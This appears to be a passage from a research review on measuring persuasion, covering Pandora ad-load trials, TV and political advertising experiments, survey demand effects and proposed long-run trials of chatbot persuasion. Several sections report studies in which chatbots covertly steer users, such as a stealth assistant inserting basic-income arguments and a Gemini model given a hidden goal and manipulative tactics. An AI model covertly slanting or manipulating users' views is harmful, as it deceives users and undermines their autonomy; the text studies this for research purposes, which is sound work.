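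Pandora randomly assigned listeners to one of nine advertising loads or to a control group with the usual load, and kept them in the same group for all 21 months. The nine loads combined three, four or six breaks an hour with one commercial per break, two per break, or an alternation between one and two. The heaviest load was designed to be four times the lightest, but the lightest group heard an average of 2.7 commercials an hour and the heaviest 5.0, because Pandora often had no suitable commercial to play and the experiment covered only its mobile app.

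A 10% increase in advertising reduced listening by about 0.2% at the start of the experiment and by about 0.7% at the end. The effect levelled off only after 12 to 15 months, so a one-month test would have found less than a third of the eventual effect. A later Pandora experiment, described in *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, varied advertising for more than seven million users over 18 months. Listening again took more than a year to stabilise, but decisions to buy a subscription stabilised in less than six months. How long an experiment must run evidently depends on which outcome it measures, even for users of the same service.

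These experiments are strong evidence that reactions to a repeated experience can build up for a year. But they measured listening and did not test whether the commercials persuaded listeners to buy anything. People on Pandora hear commercials in exchange for free music, and when there were more commercials, they gradually used the service less. Goli and colleagues suggest that listeners need time to notice a change in advertising and to alter their habits. Only about 18% of the fall in listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used Pandora. The rest came from people listening on fewer days or quitting.

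The result therefore bears most directly on how users would react to an annoying chatbot. People whose assistants repeatedly slipped in remarks about basic income were slightly less willing to keep using the service, and the Pandora results suggest that such reluctance could take many months to show up in behaviour. Users who leave hear no more arguments, so gradual annoyance would limit how much a chatbot could persuade them over time. The limit might be small, though, because the Pandora group with the heaviest ad load heard 84% more commercials than the group with the lightest and listened only 4.5% less.

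The experiment also shows why long records of ordinary use cannot replace random assignment. Goli and colleagues tried ignoring the experiment and estimating the effect from changes in individual listeners' advertising over 20 months. This made the effect on listening time look about three times its actual size. One likely reason is that people who listened for many hours used up the supply of commercials aimed at them, and so heard fewer per hour. A low advertising load would then seem to cause long listening when it was actually a result of it.

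### Small returns on familiar brands

A study by Shapiro and colleagues weighs against these signs of slow growth. It estimated how television advertising affected sales of 288 brands of packaged goods, such as yoghurt and soft drinks. American companies often buy television advertising in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week and place of a commercial depend partly on which slots are free. The researchers didn't randomise the advertising, but after allowing for differences between shops, seasons and months, they treated the remaining variation as close to random. They got nearly the same results when they compared shops on either side of the borders between television markets.

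The median brand's long-run elasticity was 0.014, so doubling its advertising would raise sales by about 1%. Two-thirds of the estimates could not be distinguished from zero. For more than 80% of brands, a typical week's advertising cost more than it earned, even counting the later sales it produced. About a third of brands made a profit on their advertising overall.

This is good evidence for weak effects, and it covers more than immediate sales. Shapiro and colleagues modeled carry-over by giving each brand a "stock" of advertising, made up of this week's commercials plus a fixed share of last week's stock. That share corresponds to weekly retention in the formula for repeated conversations. They set it at 90%, and the *Supplement to "TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability"* reports results for other values.

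| Share of the stock that carries over each week | Median long-run elasticity | Brands with a significant positive effect |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.002 | 24% |
| 50% | 0.005 | 26% |
| 75% | 0.006 | 29% |
| 90% | 0.014 | 26% |
| 95% | 0.015 | 23% |
| All of it | 0.007 | 18% |
| Estimated separately for each brand | 0.009 | 35% |

Raising the assumed carry-over rate from zero to 90% makes the median effect six times as large but doesn't much change how many brands show a positive effect. Even the most favourable value in the table implies only a small return. Researchers often can't tell from the sales figures which carry-over rate is right. If advertising has no effect on a brand's sales, there is nothing to fade, so every rate fits equally well. Researchers studying subtle remarks by chatbots have a similar problem, because the smaller an immediate effect is, the harder it is to measure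 how long it lasts.

Shapiro and colleagues' average of 0.023 is about half the 0.05 that Lodish and colleagues reported for established products, and earlier reviews of published studies gave averages above 0.15. Shapiro and colleagues suspect that those reviews gave too much weight to successful campaigns, because studies that find an effect are easier to publish. They also think television advertising may have become less effective since the 1980s. But *An Update of Real-World TV Advertising Tests*, by Hu, Hayati and colleagues, describes split-cable tests up to 2003 that suggest heavier advertising worked better from the mid-1990s. The methods differ too much to establish either trend.

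Both sets of results concern brands that shoppers already know and whose rivals also advertise. The closest parallel is an issue on which the teacher has a settled view and regularly hears both sides. A chatbot that introduced her to an unfamiliar policy would be more like an advertiser with a new product, and these low averages are weak evidence about ads for new products.

### When two million people are barely enough

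In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) examined 25 large online experiments that included $2.8 million of advertising in total. They concluded that most companies can't find out with any precision whether their advertising pays.

The 2013 draft, *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, considers a typical campaign that costs 14 cents per person. The retailer keeps half of any extra sales as gross profit, so the campaign has to raise sales by 35 cents per person to earn a healthy 25% return. But spending over two weeks averages $7 per person, with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a great deal. The required effect is 0.35 ÷ 75, or about 0.0047 standard deviations.

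To see whether an experiment could detect this, Lewis and Rao divide the effect by its standard error. With *n* people in each of two equal groups, this gives

expected t-statistic = √(n ÷ 2) × (effect ÷ SD)

A result usually needs a t-statistic of about 2 to count as statistically significant. The expected t-statistic is 3.3 with a million people in each group, but only 1.04 with 100,000 in each. Lewis and Rao calculate that the smaller experiment would miss the effect about three times in four.

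It is much harder to establish whether advertising paid for itself than whether it had any effect. Only three of the 25 experiments could reliably distinguish a 50% return from a return of zero. The median confidence interval for the return was more than 100 percentage points wide, so a company could run a campaign on a million customers and not learn whether it had made or lost a lot of money.

Lewis and Rao's results support neither reading of the AI evidence. They show that advertising could succeed by a company's standards without anyone being able to tell, not that it fails. Detecting an effect is much less of a problem for conversations that openly argue for something, because a shift of a third of an SD is about 70 times as large as the effect in Lewis and Rao's example. Even the stealth persuasion on basic income had an effect about seven times as large as the one in that example.

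Small effects on what people do, such as buying or voting, are very hard to measure. In an evenly divided vote, an effect of 0.0047 SD is about a quarter of a percentage point. If a popular chatbot's slant shifted votes by that much, an experiment with a few thousand users would almost certainly miss it, so a null result would rule out only much larger effects.

### Campaign advertisements and the days that follow

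Political advertisers face the same noise, and their opponents also spend heavily to cancel their efforts. In *The Small Effects of Political Advertising are Small Regardless of Context*, Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) tested 49 real advertisements in 59 experiments with 34,000 people, running new experiments every week during the 2016 US presidential campaign. On average, an advertisement moved ratings of a candidate by about 0.05 points on a five-point scale. The effects were small in all the circumstances they examined, including different kinds of sponsor, message and viewer. In a Yale University release, *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020), Coppock adds that effects of this size "could make the difference between winning and losing a close election".

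These experiments each measured the effect of a single exposure and were repeated with different people. They therefore suggest that one advertisement has a weak effect, but they don't test the effect of a whole campaign, which depends on how quickly each week's effect fades.

In an experiment published in 2011, Alan Gerber and colleagues measured how television advertising affected support for Rick Perry, the incumbent in the 2006 race for governor of Texas. Early in the race, Perry's campaign let the researchers randomise when its commercials began in different media markets and how heavily they ran. Interviewers polled about 1,000 voters a day. The heaviest week of advertising raised support for Perry by roughly five points, but most of the gain had disappeared a week or so later.

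The effects of chatbot conversations fade far more slowly, with more than a third typically remaining after a month. At the rate seen in Texas, weekly effects would hardly add up, so the Texas result is some of the best evidence against accumulation. But it comes from one candidate in one state, and Sides, Vavreck and Christopher Warshaw note in their work on television advertising and election results that the experiment measured what people told pollsters rather than how they voted.

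Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) randomised online political advertisements, which users saw more than 1.1 million times, and measured the effect on actual votes by comparing the Democratic vote share in different precincts. They found a small effect, estimated fairly precisely. They describe an emerging consensus that persuasive messages have limited effects in general elections, which fade fast.

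### Eight months of online advertising

A much longer experiment ran for eight months before the 2020 presidential election. Minali Aggarwal and colleagues reported in 2023 on an $8.9 million campaign aimed at two million voters in five closely contested states. The campaign chose people who seemed persuadable and followed politics little or only moderately. It showed a randomly chosen group of them social-media advertisements for Joe Biden and against Donald Trump, then checked public records to see who had voted.

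The campaign had no detectable effect on turnout overall. It seems to have raised turnout by 0.4 percentage points among people who leaned toward Biden and lowered it by 0.3 points among people who leaned toward Trump. The difference between these two effects was barely statistically significant.

This experiment is a better test of the cumulative-influence reading than most, because any influence that built up over the eight months should have been present by Election Day. Measuring turnout once was therefore enough to capture the total effect, which was small. But the advertisements were meant mainly to change people's choice of candidate, and they could have done that without changing turnout. The researchers couldn't check, because the ballot is secret. The experiment is therefore good evidence of weak effects on whether people vote, but much weaker evidence about effects on which candidate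 they prefer.

### An election without political advertisements

In *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram*, Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2026) studied the same election by removing advertisements. For the last six weeks of the campaign, they replaced all political advertisements in the feeds of randomly chosen users with commercial ones. For a third group, on Facebook only, they removed just the advertisements that campaigns had aimed at those users using lists of personal data. The study enrolled 36,906 people on Facebook and 25,925 on Instagram.

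Facebook users who kept their political advertisements saw an average of 23 a week, and Instagram users who kept theirs saw about six. Allcott and colleagues detected no effect of removing the advertisements on knowledge, polarisation, turnout or opinions of the candidates, among either Democrats or Republicans. They could rule out effects larger than 0.043 SD for most of the attitudes they measured, and larger than 0.024 SD for opinions of Trump, which is less than the effect of stealth persuasion on opinions of basic income.

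As with switching off X's algorithm, removing the advertisements couldn't undo any lasting influence of earlier ones. But if effects fade as quickly as they did in Texas, six weeks would have removed nearly all of that influence, so it must have been small.

The advertisements also exposed people to little persuasion. Democrats mostly saw advertisements for Biden, and Republicans mostly saw ones for Trump. Of the presidential advertisements, 46% asked for donations and only 26% tried to persuade. The experiment shows that the advertising people received in those weeks made little difference, but that advertising was quite different from a chatbot arguing against a user's position every day.

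Even these precise results don't rule out effects that a campaign would want to pay for. According to a research brief from the Cato Institute, $1,000 of additional advertising gained a party at most 30 net votes. Earlier research estimated that television advertising gained six votes per $1,000. The experiment's results are therefore consistent with online advertising having gained nothing or having been several times better value than television.

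Voters' minds are also unusually hard to change in a presidential race. The New Republic reports that Vavreck and two co-authors, using data from 2000 to 2018, found significantly larger effects of television advertising in less prominent races, although the effects were still small. In these races, the volume of advertising mattered more than the quality of any single ad. Voters were also most likely to ask Claude for help deciding on this kind of race on Election Day in 2026.

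## What survey answers capture and miss

Unlike advertisers, who can check purchases, researchers who study AI persuasion mostly have to rely on what people say, usually within minutes of talking to a chatbot. If the schoolteacher's rating of the fuel tax rises by ten points in such a study, the chatbot's real influence on her may be smaller or larger than ten points, or of a different kind.

### Why surveys might overstate influence

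A long-standing worry is that participants guess what the researchers hope to find and answer accordingly. These demand effects seem like a serious risk in AI experiments because the chatbot argues for one side, and participants then answer the same questions they answered ten minutes earlier. They can easily tell which way their answers are supposed to move.

In *Demand Effects in Survey Experiments*, Mummolo and Peterson (2018) repeated five published political science experiments with more than 12,000 participants and told a randomly chosen group what result to expect. If participants tried to give researchers the expected result, this should have made the effects larger, but on average it made no difference. Even a 25-cent bonus for confirming the hypothesis had an effect on only one of the two survey platforms. In the worst case they calculate, participants who guess the hypothesis without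 being told might inflate an effect from about 18 points to 21.

de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, deliberately changed what participants thought the researchers wanted in 11 standard tasks. They estimate that demand could typically shift answers by about 0.13 SD, or four points on a scale with an SD of 30. The overt conversation in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* moved people by 0.36 SD, so most of that effect would survive a correction of this size. de Quidt, Vesterlund and Wilson (2026), in *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?*, review the later evidence and also conclude that the potential impact is limited.

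Demand effects may be larger in chatbot experiments than in ordinary surveys, so these results may understate them. Only a third of Mummolo and Peterson's participants guessed the hypothesis unaided, and many couldn't identify it even after being told. The blog post *hey participants in survey experiments arent paying attention* (2019) discusses Gaurav Sood's view that demand effects look weak because participants are inattentive. Participants who type seven replies to a chatbot are presumably paying attention. Still, demand effects would have to be two or three times the usual estimates to explain a ten-point shift.

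The comparison with human persuaders also makes it unlikely that a wish to please the researchers explains the results. Participants didn't know whether their partner was a person or an AI, so this wish should have affected their answers equally in both cases. It could explain the AI's large lead over ordinary Prolific workers only if people find it more awkward to disagree with a better argument.

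Small effects are more vulnerable to experimenter demand, the pressure participants feel to give the answers they think researchers want. *The Effect of Experimenter Demand on Inference* reports that deliberately putting strong pressure on participants never eliminated or reversed a real effect, but sometimes produced a false positive in large online samples where there was no effect. The stealth effect on opinions of basic income, 0.034 SD, is small enough for this to matter, and the stealth group was slightly more likely to think the service was trying to persuade them.

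Researchers can check whether participants are changing their answers to please them by looking at people who didn't notice any persuasion. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment in which 73% of participants thought the researchers were studying effects on political attitudes. But one group did not see the creators they followed as political, and their policy views still moved to the left. A desire to please the researchers is unlikely to explain that shift.

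Even sincere answers can also exaggerate how much AI persuades people in ordinary life. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026), in *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, point out that most research on AI persuasion measures attitudes after enforced exposure. Researchers also tend to measure them before the effect could fade.

The choice of issue also affects the results. Lauderdale and co-authors divide the variation in people's policy answers into a part that follows from their general ideology, a part that is personal but stable, and a part that changes from one survey to the next. The unstable part includes answers from people who have no real opinion but tick a box anyway. After ten minutes discussing the subject with a chatbot, such a person will probably think of its arguments first. The gap between the shifts on psychedelics and on Harris and Trump fits this explanation.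 An average over unfamiliar issues will therefore overstate the effect on questions people have thought about for years.

### Why surveys might understate it

Random error in answers makes an effect look smaller when researchers report it in SDs. Suppose people's real opinions of the fuel tax have an SD of 24 points and a chatbot raises them by six points on average, which is 6 ÷ 24 = 0.25 SD. If people also answer a little carelessly, adding random error with an SD of 18 points, the answers have an SD of

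√(24² + 18²) = 30

and the same shift is now 6 ÷ 30 = 0.20 SD. The shift in points is still six, because random errors cancel out in the group averages. Averaging three equally noisy questions would bring the effect back up to about 0.23 SD, provided the errors are independent.

In *The Strength of Issues*, Ansolabehere, Rodden and Snyder (2008) average answers to several questions and argue that voters' policy views are more stable than single questions suggest. If they are right, some people who seem to have no opinion do have one, but were asked a poor question.

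Random error in survey answers can't hide a large effect, though. *Measurement error when surveying issue positions* estimates that about 76% of the variation in answers to issue questions is valid and 23% is random error. With that much error, an effect measured in SDs is about 0.87 of its true size (the square root of 0.76). Correcting the stealth effect for this would raise it from 0.034 to 0.039 SD.

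Coarse scales can also hide small changes in opinion. If the teacher's opinion rises from 62 to 66 on a 100-point scale, she will probably tick the same box on a five-point one. In a large sample, some people will be close enough to a boundary to cross it, so the average still moves. But the same study found that five-point scales generally gave better data than 11-point ones.

Asking the same question twice could raise the estimated effect, because participants may change their second answer to please the researchers, or lower it, because they may repeat their first answer to seem consistent. *Repeated measure designs in survey experiments* notes that the influential advice to ask before and after rests on six experiments with convenience samples, which included many practised survey-takers.

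Poor attention probably hides some influence as well. *Divergent Paths to Depolarization* (2026) excluded 27% of the completed submissions from its first session after quality checks, and questioned whether all the remaining participants engaged deeply enough with the chatbot to show its full effect.

A harder problem is that the control group may already have been influenced. Suppose months of ordinary chatbot use have moved all the participants three points toward the fuel tax. Both groups then start three points higher, and the experiment measures only what one more conversation adds. If effects add up, the experiment measures that conversation's effect correctly but leaves out the earlier three points. If later conversations add less than earlier ones, it also understates what the first conversations did. As daily use spreads, it is getting harder to find people whom chatbots could not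 have influenced before the study.

A chatbot may also influence things the survey doesn't measure. The teacher's rating of the tax might stay at 50 while she comes to see it as the most important issue in the election, much as X's algorithm changed its users' priorities. She might trust her newspaper less, or take more of her questions to the chatbot. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) argue that persuasion includes slow changes like these, including new habits of looking for information, and that defining it by short-term attitude surveys is too narrow.

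Transcripts from the experiment in which GPT-4 Turbo argued against conspiracy theories show that some participants dismissed the chatbot as naive. One told it, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows". The average fall in belief doesn't indicate whether such people left the conversation with less trust in AI or in the official sources it cited.

### Attitudes and actions

People's behaviour is often a better guide to what they want than their ratings are, but self-reports of behaviour can be badly wrong. In the experiment on social media creators, the researchers checked turnout and found that 28% of participants had said they voted when they hadn't. Carrillo and colleagues asked their participants to divide an imaginary €100 between themselves and a charity, so giving money away cost them nothing.

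The two experiments in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* used real petitions. A model spent about seven minutes urging some participants to sign, while others chatted about a neutral subject such as recycling. A signature counted only if the person completed a form on a separate website and agreed to receive emails from the organisation. Participants who had been urged to sign were 12.8 percentage points more likely to do so than the others in the first experiment, and 19.7 points more likely in the second.

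In the second experiment, the conversations raised support ratings for the petition by 0.15 SD, which would look like a modest influence on its own, but they also produced nearly one extra signature for every five people.

Versions of the AI that changed attitudes more did not detectably produce more signatures. The correlation was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and instructions in the first experiment, and 0.18 across the eight persuasive strategies in the second. With so few data points, both estimates are imprecise. By a standard calculation, the first is compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly −0.5 to 0.5. The eight strategies also raised signing by fairly similar amounts, from 16 to 24 points, so there wasn't much difference to predict.

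Other results are stronger evidence that the two kinds of influence work differently. Giving people facts about the issue was among the most effective strategies for changing attitudes but the least effective for getting signatures. Attitudes shifted more in conditions where participants said they had learned more (a correlation of 0.87 in the first experiment), but reported learning had no detectable relation to signing (−0.15).

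The conversations also changed attitudes mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, but increased signing mainly among those who did. The researchers checked that this difference wasn't merely because supporters' ratings were already too high to rise much. If the teacher already favours a fuel tax, a chatbot may barely change her rating but still get her to write to her representative, which she had been meaning to do for months.

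These comparisons show that ratings are a poor guide to which chatbot will get the most people to act. Because the comparisons are between conditions rather than individuals, they don't show whether a person whose own rating rose was more likely to sign.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) also measured beliefs and behaviour separately. This Google DeepMind study had 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. Some discussed a policy, an investment or a health supplement with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them to one side. The researchers told one version of the model to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear, and another not to deceive anyone. A control group read cards that also favoured one side, so the study measures the AI's effect beyond that of one-sided reading.

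The table gives results for the version without instructions to manipulate. The middle column covers only people who began on the opposite side from the AI or the cards.

| Subject | Switched sides, AI against cards | Gave up or risked money, AI against cards |
|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 46% against 31% | 15% against 12% donated |
| Investment | 62% against 35% | 60% against 52% staked a bonus |
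| Health supplements | 41% against 46% | 10% against 10% paid for a trial |

Beliefs and spending moved together to some extent. Both changed most for investments, and neither changed detectably for supplements. But spending changed much less than the shifts in belief would have led researchers to expect, and the difference in policy donations could be due to chance. The manipulative version also changed more people's minds about supplements than the cards did (55% against 46%) without detectably increasing purchases. In the petition experiments, by contrast, small shifts in attitude came with large increases in signing. I don't think either result gives a general rule for predicting how much behavior will change from a shift in belief or attitude.

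The petition measure in the policy results separates action from belief less cleanly than it seems to. Signing a petition was slightly more common with the AI (39% versus 34%), but each participant received a petition that matched their own final opinion, so someone the AI had failed to persuade could sign against its position. Akbulut and colleagues describe the outcome as signing a petition aligned with the AI's goal. If they counted only those signatures, part of the increase reflects the larger number of people who ended up on the AI's side.

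Measuring real actions doesn't remove every problem with surveys either. Signing a petition takes a minute or so, and participants may sign partly because they think the researchers want them to. The donations the AI raised for Save the Children were also small. In *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, Google DeepMind's summary of its study, King (2026) cautions that behaviour in the laboratory doesn't necessarily predict behaviour elsewhere.

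### A changed answer and a changed preference

Suppose the teacher opposes the fuel tax before a conversation and supports it afterwards, and that both answers are sincere. She may still want exactly what she wanted before. One simple way to see this is to treat support for a policy as a sum over its consequences:

support = sum of (value she places on an outcome × change she expects the policy to cause)

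Say she gives clean air a weight of 2 and her household budget a weight of 3. She expects the tax to improve the air by one unit and harm her budget by one unit, so her support is 2 × 1 − 3 × 1 = −1. The chatbot then tells her that a rebate would cover her costs, and she believes it. She now expects no harm to her budget, so her support rises to 2, though both weights are the same as before.

Alternatively, the chatbot could convince her that clean air matters twice as much as she had thought. Her support would then be 4 × 1 − 3 × 1 = 1. She would again move from opposition to support, but this time because her preferences had changed. A researcher who asks only whether she supports the tax can't tell the two cases apart.

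She may also have started to read the question differently. If "fuel tax" meant petrol for her car before the conversation and fuel for private jets after it, she has answered two different questions. Roush and Sood (2026), in *An Unclear Gap*, show how easily context affects answers. They gave Americans figures showing small falls in unemployment and inflation, and mentioned either President Obama or the Republican Congress. People rated the changes 5 to 10 points less favourably, on a 0 to 100 scale, when the question mentioned the party they opposed. That difference is close to the effect of many AI conversations, even though everyone saw the same economic figures.

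Most of the shifts in AI experiments probably come from new beliefs about facts and consequences, since attitudes shift more when people hear more factual claims and say they have learned more. These shifts still count as influence, because the teacher would vote differently if she believed the rebate existed, whether or not it did. But they are weaker evidence that AI changes what people want.

To tell these changes apart, researchers could ask about outcomes separately from policies. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026), participants said how much they would like each outcome to increase or decrease before a person or a model tried to change their choice of policy. Asking again afterwards would show whether those wishes had changed. The method is difficult, though, because stated wishes don't always match choices. The researchers discarded 224 trials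 in which a participant's first choice wasn't the policy that best fitted their survey answers.

A change in preference should also affect views of other policies. If the teacher now cares more about clean air, she should become keener on electric buses. If she has only heard about the rebate, her opinion of buses shouldn't change, and showing her that the rebate doesn't exist could reverse her view of the tax. Asking her to explain in her own words what the tax covers would show whether she now reads the question differently.

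The shopping experiment in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) comes close to such a reversal test. Participants chose a book and could keep it or take a dollar instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and let everyone choose again. The share keeping their book fell by about five percentage points where a chatbot had tried to persuade people, and by 1.2 points, which could be chance, where the sponsored books had only been placed in search results. Some people evidently valued the book less once they knew why the chatbot had recommended it. Those who kept it may have wanted it, or they may have preferred not to admit a mistake.

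### Can unmeasured outcomes count as evidence?

Proponents of the minimal-effects reading can object that listing what surveys leave out is not evidence of influence. If nobody has measured whether chatbots change people's priorities, the effect could be large, small or zero. Treating the gap as a sign of hidden influence would also make the cumulative-influence reading impossible to refute, because some outcome will always be unmeasured.

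This objection is valid. Missing measurements should make both sides less certain, but they don't make a large effect more likely.

However, the objection applies equally to claims that AI has little influence on what people want. The stealth experiment is good evidence about opinions of basic income over eight weeks, but very weak evidence about the teacher's career plans or whom she trusts.

Researchers have also measured some of the neglected outcomes, with mixed results. For instance, using a warm or agreeable chatbot for weeks made people somewhat more open to companionship or advice from AI, but the agreeable one didn't detectably reduce the time they spent with other people. These results are a reason to measure more than policy opinions, though they give little reason to assume that unmeasured effects are large.

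## Study designs that could separate the two readings

The stealth experiment left open whether its effect was small because people heard so few arguments or because those arguments had faded by the final survey. Kirk and colleagues compared a month of conversations with a single one, but the people who talked all month had also talked more recently. A better trial would vary the amount of argument people hear and the length of time over which they hear it independently.

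### One conversation on several timetables

Researchers could give several thousand people the same assistant for seven months and choose a policy on which few of them have firm views, such as a fuel tax. They would prepare conversations of six arguments each and randomly assign people to seven groups. In the control group, the assistant never argues about the tax. Two groups have a single conversation, one in the first month and the other in the sixth. Another group hears one argument a month for six months, the same total dose as one conversation. A monthly group has a new conversation every month, and a stopping group does the same but ends after three months. An optional group is offered the same monthly conversations but loses nothing by declining.

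The table shows the effect on attitudes, in SDs, one month after the sixth conversation. Both columns assume that a conversation initially moves people by 0.36 SD, as the overt conversation about basic income did, and that a single argument has a sixth of that effect. They also assume that 45% of any effect remains after a month (a weekly retention of 0.82). The minimal-effects column assumes that only the latest exposure counts, while the cumulative-influence column assumes that effects add.

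| Group | Minimal-effects reading | Cumulative-influence reading |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 0 | 0 |
| One conversation in month 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| One conversation in month 6 | 0.16 | 0.16 |
| One argument a month | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| A conversation every month | 0.16 | 0.29 |
| A conversation every month, stopping after three | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A conversation every month, optional | Close to 0, because few accept | Well above 0 |

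Researchers have to compare the monthly group with people whose only conversation was in month 6. The monthly group would be 0.16 SD ahead of the month-1 group even if repetition had added nothing.

The optional group tests whether people choose to have repeated conversations at all. Simon and Tadepalli could accept that the effects of repeated conversations add up in a paid trial and still expect almost no effect in this group.

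The researchers would repeat the survey six and twelve months after the last conversation. If effects kept fading at the same rate, none would remain by six months. But Hackenburg and colleagues found about 14% of the AI's effect remaining after a median of ten months. If remainders of that size add up, the monthly group would still be 0.30 SD from the control group twelve months after the last conversation, while the month-6 group would be only 0.05 SD from it. That gap of 0.25 SD is about twice the 0.13 SD expected between the two groups at one month.

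### Additions for particular doubts

The researchers could test whether familiarity makes a chatbot more persuasive by surveying both single-conversation groups one month after each group's conversation. The month-6 group would have used the assistant for months before its conversation, so its views should shift more than the other group's if the trust users develop when asking about recipes carries over to tax questions. Switching on the assistant's memory for a random half of every group would show whether stored details about the user make it more persuasive.

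A random half of each group could also receive a monthly newsletter arguing the other side. On the minimal-effects reading, the newsletter should remove most of the effect. If members of the stopping group drift back toward their original views while the monthly group holds steady, continued exposure maintains the effect, as Broockman and Kalla suspected of Fox News.

Researchers would also need logs of what the assistant said, since in the stealth experiment it often mentioned basic income without arguing its assigned side. The main analysis has to include everyone assigned to each group. Comparing only the conversations that turned to tax could mislead, because the assistant can change what people bring to it. *When Both Sides Adapt* (Li, 2026) gives an invented example of two models that draft emails. One is at least as good as the other on routine and difficult requests, but its good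 early drafts encourage people to bring it harder ones, so its overall success rate ends up lower (81% against 87%). An assistant that argues about tax could similarly lead people to raise the subject more often, or to avoid it.

According to *Talk2AI*, much research on AI persuasion treats attitude change as a single end-point. Monthly surveys would show whether the effect rises, levels off or reverses, and measuring real actions would show whether it extends to behaviour. In *Taming Toxic Talk* (2026), chatbots talked with people who had posted toxic comments online. A sizable minority expressed reflection, and some said they were willing to change, but the researchers detected no difference in later behaviour between people who had talked to a chatbot and a control group. Whether a conversation had been reflective or hostile didn't predict behaviour either. To measure actions, the fuel-tax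 trial could offer participants real petitions on both sides and, at each follow-up, a new sum of money to keep or donate.

### How many people it would take

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real. In a two-sided test at the usual 5% level, the effect then has to be about 2.8 times its standard error. The 2,566 respondents in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* gave a standard error of 0.018 SD, and standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of people, so

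respondents needed = 2,566 × (2.8 × 0.018 ÷ effect)²

| Effect to detect (SD) | Example | Respondents in the two groups together |
|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | One overt conversation | 50 |
| 0.13 | The monthly group's lead over the month-6 group, if effects add | 390 |
| 0.05 | One argument a month, if effects add | 2,600 |
| 0.034 | The stealth effect on basic income | 5,600 |
| 0.017 | Half the stealth effect | 22,600 |
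| 0.01 | A very slight slant | 65,000 |

Detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many people, because the standard error also has to halve. If the true stealth effect is 0.034 SD, an experiment of the same size would find it in a two-sided test only about half the time. By contrast, *Tailored to you* planned for 380 people per group, which was plenty to detect its target difference of 0.30 SD.

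Even these numbers depend on asking people about the policy several times beforehand. Velez and colleagues had six earlier measures of each person's views on basic income, which let them subtract most of the stable differences between people. They made no such adjustment in their social-media pilot, where 2,922 respondents gave a standard error of 0.038 SD. Without it, reaching 0.018 SD would have taken about 13,000 people. This is only a rough measure of the benefit, because opinions on the two subjects may not be equally stable. Averaging several surveys after the conversations would reduce the noise further, but it would also make any rise or fall in the effect harder to see.

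Longer conversations are a poor substitute for more participants. Li uses a simple model in which each reply affects the user's next prompt, and that prompt affects the next reply. Longer conversations make a comparison of two language models more precise when this feedback is weak, but less precise when it is strong, because chance differences early in a conversation grow. Li's model concerns how well the language models perform, not users' attitudes, but a trial of feedback between users and chatbots could have the same problem.

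With 1,300 respondents in each of its seven groups, the fuel-tax trial could detect every important difference in the table of predictions except the one between 0.03 and 0.05 SD for one argument a month. Detecting that difference would take about 14,000 people in two groups. The trial would also have limited power to show how memory or a rival newsletter changes an effect, because comparing an effect between two halves of a sample doubles the standard error. It could detect only changes of about 0.10 SD or more, which would be enough to detect a newsletter that removed a third of the monthly group's expected effect.

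Studies with yes-or-no outcomes need even more participants. At the precision of the imaginary referendum on basic income, detecting a one-percentage-point shift would take about 37,000.

Recruitment is another obstacle. Velez and colleagues emailed 4.97 million voters to recruit 3,160 participants, 81% of whom answered the final survey. At those rates, the fuel-tax trial would need nearly 18 million emails, and a test for an effect of 0.01 SD would need more than 120 million. Paid survey panels could supply enough people for the fuel-tax trial, but the larger test would probably need to use a company's own users as participants.

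### University platforms, company holdouts and sudden changes

Researchers who build their own chatbot service can control what it argues, keep complete logs and survey the same people for months. Their main problem is keeping those people in the study. In Hackenburg and colleagues' studies of political attitudes, about 69% of participants answered the follow-up survey five to ten months later. Equal dropout across groups mostly reduces precision, but the comparison becomes biased if people leave because they dislike the assistant's arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues found unequal dropout in two of their experiments, but the AI's advantage remained when they recalculated the results under worst-case assumptions about who had left. Such calculations are less useful when the effect is tiny.

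Participants can also keep using ChatGPT or Claude alongside the researchers' assistant. If a participant takes half her questions elsewhere, the assistant has about half as many chances to persuade her, and its effect will look weak partly because she used it less. Researchers could ask about other chatbots in every survey, but they couldn't reasonably forbid participants from using them.

AI companies could avoid the recruitment problem with a holdout, a random group of users who go without a feature for years. Facebook has had one since 2013. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2025) explains that the company randomly assigned 0.5% of users, when they joined, to a news feed without ads for as long as they used the site. In 2022 the researchers surveyed 53,083 people from the holdout and the ordinary feed. The median user without ads wanted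 $31.95 to give up Facebook for a month, and the median user with ads wanted $31.04, a difference the researchers could not distinguish from zero.

An AI company could withhold memory or a warm manner in the same way. A holdout of 0.5% of 700 million weekly users would contain 3.5 million people. If 3% of them answered a survey, the company could compare about 100,000 people with a larger group of ordinary users and detect a difference of about 0.01 SD, even without earlier measurements. This would show how the feature affects people's opinions, advice-seeking or time with friends, but testing the effect of a deliberate slant would require a company willing to add one.

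Low survey response could easily swamp such a small effect, though. On Facebook, 3.1% of the holdout responded, compared with 2.4% of people who saw advertisements, so nearly a quarter of the holdout's respondents may have been people who wouldn't have answered if they had seen the advertisements. If they differed from the other respondents by 0.1 SD, that would create a false difference of about 0.02 SD.

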